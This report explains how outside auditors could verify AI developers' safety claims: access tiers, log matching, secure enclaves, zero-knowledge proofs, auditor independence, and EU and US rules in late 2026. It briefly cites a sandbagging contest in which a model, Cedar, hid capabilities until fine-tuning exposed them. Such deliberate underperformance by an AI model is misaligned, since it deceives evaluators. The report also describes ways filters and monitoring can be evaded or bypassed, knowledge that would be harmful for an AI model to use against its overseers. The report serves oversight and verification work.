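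To measure how often something happens in real use, an auditor needs a random sample of traffic logs. For example, an auditor could check Anthropic's statement that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions by drawing 2,000 sessions at random. If the safeguards had triggered in 70 of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from 2.8% to 4.4%, which would support the claim. The auditor wouldn't have to read any conversations, because a log of which sessions triggered the safeguards would be enough.

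To check a capability ceiling, the auditor needs a version of the model without refusal training or filters, and permission to train it further. In the sandbagging contest, the blue team thought Cedar was safe until training raised its scores. The auditor also needs a correct solution to train on and a definition of the threshold that the model supposedly falls below. A fine-tuning service that accepts the auditor's own data would often be enough, without a copy of the weights, provided it doesn't reject dangerous examples.

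Verifying claims about a developer's process requires access to records and staff, but often not to the model. If a company says it tested a model before release, the auditor can check the dates and versions in the test records, compare them with the record of the release decision, and ask the staff who ran the tests what went wrong. A claim that the model's weights are secure is harder to verify. Access logs, incident reports and attempted break-ins by a hired team can all raise an auditor's confidence, but they can't rule out a theft that left no trace.

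### Checking that a filter runs on all traffic

Configuration claims need the most varied evidence. For example, OpenAI states that a two-tier system scans messages in all conversations with Astra. The first tier is a fast classifier, so if the statement is true, every message should have a verdict from it.

Public queries can't settle this, because a dangerous answer could mean either that the classifier didn't run or that one of the tiers misclassified the message. If the system blocks the message, the auditor learns only that it blocked one message from one account.

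Seeing the classifier's verdicts removes this ambiguity. The four firms that attacked Astra's safeguards could see blocking decisions at different stages. But these verdicts cover only the auditor's own messages, and the company knows which interface the auditor is using.

Source code and deployment settings show which products send their messages to the classifier, so they could reveal one that nobody connected. The auditor should also find out what happens when the classifier crashes or is overloaded. If the service answers without it, the claim is false during every such failure, and the incident log should show how often that happens. Engineers may also know of customers with an exemption that isn't in the documents.

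The best ordinary evidence is a comparison of two logs, one of the messages that Astra answered and one of the classifier's verdicts. If the auditor draws 3,000 answered messages at random and finds a verdict for each, the zero-failure bound puts the unscanned share below 0.1%. On a service that handles 100 million messages a day, that could still leave nearly 100,000 unscanned each day. A program can check every answered message, instead of a sample, by matching the two logs in full.

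But the company keeps both logs and could leave the same messages out of each. To test for this, the auditor can send messages from ordinary accounts through every product and ask for the log entries only later. Under IMMACULATE, a scheme for auditing providers, the auditor also requests proof only after the answer has arrived. Billing records and computing-power figures provide another check, because answering a message uses computing power and costs money even if the logs omit it.

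If a company were willing to forge its records, full verification would require proof from every server that its software can't release an answer without a verdict from the classifier, and confirmation that the company had no other servers. Even then, the auditor would have verified only that the classifier runs, and a classifier that approved every message would pass.

### From structured access to assurance levels

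Developers can allow deeper tests without handing over the model. In 2022 Toby Shevlane described "structured access", in which people use a model through a controlled interface while the developer keeps the model. Shevlane was mainly concerned with releasing AI systems safely. In 2023 Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager applied the idea to outside research and investigated what access researchers needed.

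Two schemes from January 2026 try to define how much access an audit should have. Charnock and colleagues describe three access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities. Each level includes everything in the one before it:

| | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, versions saved during training, a helpful-only version, raw reasoning, filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, summary statements about internal tests, design and performance of the filters | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
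| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the auditor's data, output probabilities, control over how the model picks words, filter verdicts | Deployment settings, detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the auditor specifies, direct tests of the filters | Full internal test reports and transcripts, contents of the training data, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Releases that depend on the test results |

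Charnock and colleagues think leading developers could offer AL2 now with little added security risk, though they found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model. AL2 would be enough to verify many claims about capability ceilings, because it allows fine-tuning. They designed the levels for testing capabilities, and even AL3 doesn't include records of real traffic or interviews with staff, so it wouldn't verify how often a filter triggers in real use or whether the weights are secure.

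Brundage and colleagues instead grade audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. Their four AI Assurance Levels cover the company as well as its models:

| Level | Time and main access | Can detect | Can't detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions with filters on or off, raw reasoning, output scores, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures of safeguards, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
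| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, records of decisions and incidents, interviews across the company | Negligence, selective reporting of good results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs, serious misstatements | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
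| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. The figures for AAL-3 and AAL-4 are especially speculative, since nobody has yet carried out an audit at either level.

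Even AAL-1 gives much more access than the public has. A customer can't switch off the filters, compare versions from different stages of training or question the staff. AAL-1 also includes the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, which Charnock and colleagues count as grey-box access.

AAL-1 still provides only modest assurance. Auditors would typically conclude that a three-week evaluation found no evidence of a dangerous ability, which fails to refute the developer's claim without verifying it. At AAL-2, auditors could reproduce a sample of the company's tests and confirm that it followed its release procedure. That would verify a claim about the company's process, provided the company had not set out to deceive them.

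Brundage and colleagues recommend that frontier developers in general meet AAL-1 and that the leading ones soon reach AAL-2. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily. The METR investigators who spent six days at OpenAI had some of the access AAL-2 calls for, such as interviews and internal records, but an AAL-2 assessment takes months.

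An auditor checking a single claim doesn't need a whole level of access. For example, matching the two logs for OpenAI's filter would require one item of deep access and almost nothing else on the list.

### How the technical means work

The simplest way to protect a model during an audit is to run the auditor's code on the developer's computers. For example, an auditor who wants to use gradients to search for attacks can send the search program to the developer, who runs it on the model and returns the attacks that worked. The developer can limit the output so that the auditor doesn't receive enough data to reconstruct part of the model.

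This gives the auditor the results of a white-box test, but the auditor has to trust that the developer loaded the right model, ran the program unchanged and returned the real results. The developer may also see the tests and could train the next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that stop the company from observing or influencing the tests.

A secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that encrypts whatever it holds so that even the machine's owner can't read it, can protect both the developer's model and the auditor's tests. Each side supplies its material in encrypted form. In a step called attestation, the chip then uses its own secret key to sign a hash of the software it has loaded. Each side compares this hash with the hash of software it has already inspected, and releases the key to its own data only if the two match. The enclave then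 runs the tests and outputs only the agreed result, such as a score.

If the chip is sound, the score came from running the agreed software on the supplied model and tests. Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the auditor still doesn't know whether customers get the same model. Recording a hash or fingerprint of the model would help the auditor check.

OpenMined, a group that builds software for this purpose, has tried the approach with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on Nvidia's H100 chips. Brundage and colleagues report that these trials used only small systems that were not in commercial service, so the trials show that the method can work, but not that it can handle a long audit of a leading model. Charnock and colleagues write that enclaves still require all the parties to be online at once.

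A zero-knowledge proof lets the auditor rely on cryptography instead of trusting the chip. The developer first commits to its weights, for example by publishing a hash of them. It then runs the auditor's test and produces a proof that the reported output came from those weights. Anyone can check the proof, and it reveals nothing else about the weights. The auditor still needs evidence that customers are using the committed model.

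The main obstacle is the computing power needed to produce such a proof. Charnock and colleagues think privacy tools of this kind need to become more efficient on large computations before companies can rely on them widely.

Hardware attestation can also cover a whole service, not just one test. Each server's chip would sign a hash of the software it had started, and the auditor would compare that hash with the hash of the version that includes the filter. A company might use this to show that it hadn't quietly removed the filter from some of its servers. The comparison would prove nothing about servers missing from the auditor's list, or about chips that someone had altered. At AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues would therefore have auditors take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and pay rewards to insiders who report hidden computers.

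All of these methods establish which computation took place, but the auditor still has to judge whether the test was good or the filter useful.

### Objections to deeper access

Developers worry about leaks. An auditor who trains a model and studies its filters will learn ways around its safeguards, and a dishonest one could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. An auditor who works for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and suggest precautions that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, reading rooms on the company's premises, and access only to what each auditor's job requires. Companies negotiating a merger, for example, let separate "clean teams" study each other's secrets. These precautions reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, and they make the most sense if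 auditors request only the access they need to check the claim.

Answering auditors' questions and preparing records take up staff time. A long evaluation can also delay a release, or the model may change so much during the evaluation that the auditors test the wrong version. Charnock and colleagues recommend that each company appoint one person to manage the audit and follow a common standard instead of negotiating every contract afresh. The AI Evaluator Forum has published such a standard, AEF-1, which calls for enough technical access to assess the characteristics under evaluation. The costs that Brundage and colleagues estimate are a weak objection for the largest developers. Delay matters more to them because competitors might release their own models first.

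An auditor who works inside a company for years may come to share its point of view. The auditor depends on the company for access, and perhaps for a future job. AAL-3 increases this risk because it requires engagements lasting several years. Brundage and colleagues propose a waiting period for anyone moving between auditing and the industry, in either direction, and an oversight body that can inspect the audit. Using several auditors also helps, though AAL-3 still assumes that at least one of them is honest and competent.

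The company usually pays the auditor too. An Illinois law passed in 2026 will require annual audits of large AI developers. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before the final vote lets the developer pay the auditor but forbids payment that depends on the findings. It also bars either party from having a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent the crudest kind of influence, but an auditor could still soften a report in the hope of getting next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues would have someone other than the audited company pay for audits at AAL-3.

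Fear of ruin didn't stop the accounting firm Arthur Andersen from approving the accounts of the energy company Enron, and the firm later collapsed. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites the collapse to support the view, held by some advocates, that reputation will keep auditors honest. The example works at least as well against that view.

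Redaction can leave the public with a conclusion and little of the evidence. The same Illinois text lets a developer redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but the developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. Even the state's attorney general receives the redacted report. Brundage and colleagues would give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. An auditor could also state publicly whether the redacted passages affect the conclusions, as METR did after its investigation at OpenAI.

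Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician and auditor, thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents. He is probably right about process claims. A written policy shows what staff were supposed to do, but an engineer can explain that everyone skipped a step before a deadline. However, people forget, and a company can choose and prepare the staff an auditor meets. Nobody could say from memory what share of 100 million messages went through a filter. Interviews are most useful for working out which records to request, and Brundage and colleagues also propose protected channels for employees to report what those records leave out.

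### What the rules require in December 2026

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives the most detailed account of access. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must arrange independent external evaluations of their models for systemic risk, unless a model is comparably safe to a proven one or reasonable efforts fail to secure qualified evaluators. The code's examples of adequate access include activations, gradients, output scores, raw reasoning and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It also treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues.

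Because these are only examples, companies can argue about which ones a given model requires. Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum under the code, although AL1 includes neither activations nor gradients. But the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) states that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Charnock and colleagues equate AL2 with the state of the art, so a company would have a weak case for offering only AL1 for a risky new model.

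The AI Act itself is binding. The European Commission's *Article 92* page explains that the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, appoint independent experts, and request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. An implementing regulation from the Commission repeats this wording. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft rules for using this power also covered model weights and hosting infrastructure, where an auditor would look to check a configuration claim. Article 92 gives this access to the Commission and the experts it appoints, so an auditor hired by a company can't invoke it.

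In the United States, only Illinois requires an audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that the duty starts on 1 January 2028 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The auditor must check whether the company has substantially complied with the act and assess its internal controls. The act requires the company to follow its own published safety framework, so the audit will cover some process claims, but it doesn't have to include any test of a model.

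The pre-final text of the Illinois act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require auditors to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists access requirements in the bill that both chambers passed. But the pre-final access clause doesn't mention weights, filters or queries, and a company could dispute whether "materials" includes the model. A separate clause forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A false safety claim could therefore have legal consequences even if no auditor had tested the model.

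California and New York require large developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither state's law has an equivalent of Illinois's audit, so neither gives auditors a right of access. The Transparency Coalition reports that California lawmakers also enacted measures in 2026 to develop standards for AI auditors and create a state register that auditors must be on to offer AI audits. Those measures cover who may audit a company and how, but they don't require developers to give auditors access.

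The White House accord of 29 September 2026 promises an audit but does not define it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding.

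The six companies have to hire their auditors by the end of December, but Stan reports that they have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for their safety controls. The auditors could therefore start work before the standards they are meant to check are in place.

The accord's reported terms give the auditor no right of access. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the complaint is fair. One company could commission months of work with grey-box access and staff interviews, another could pay for a week of queries, and both could say they had kept their promise.
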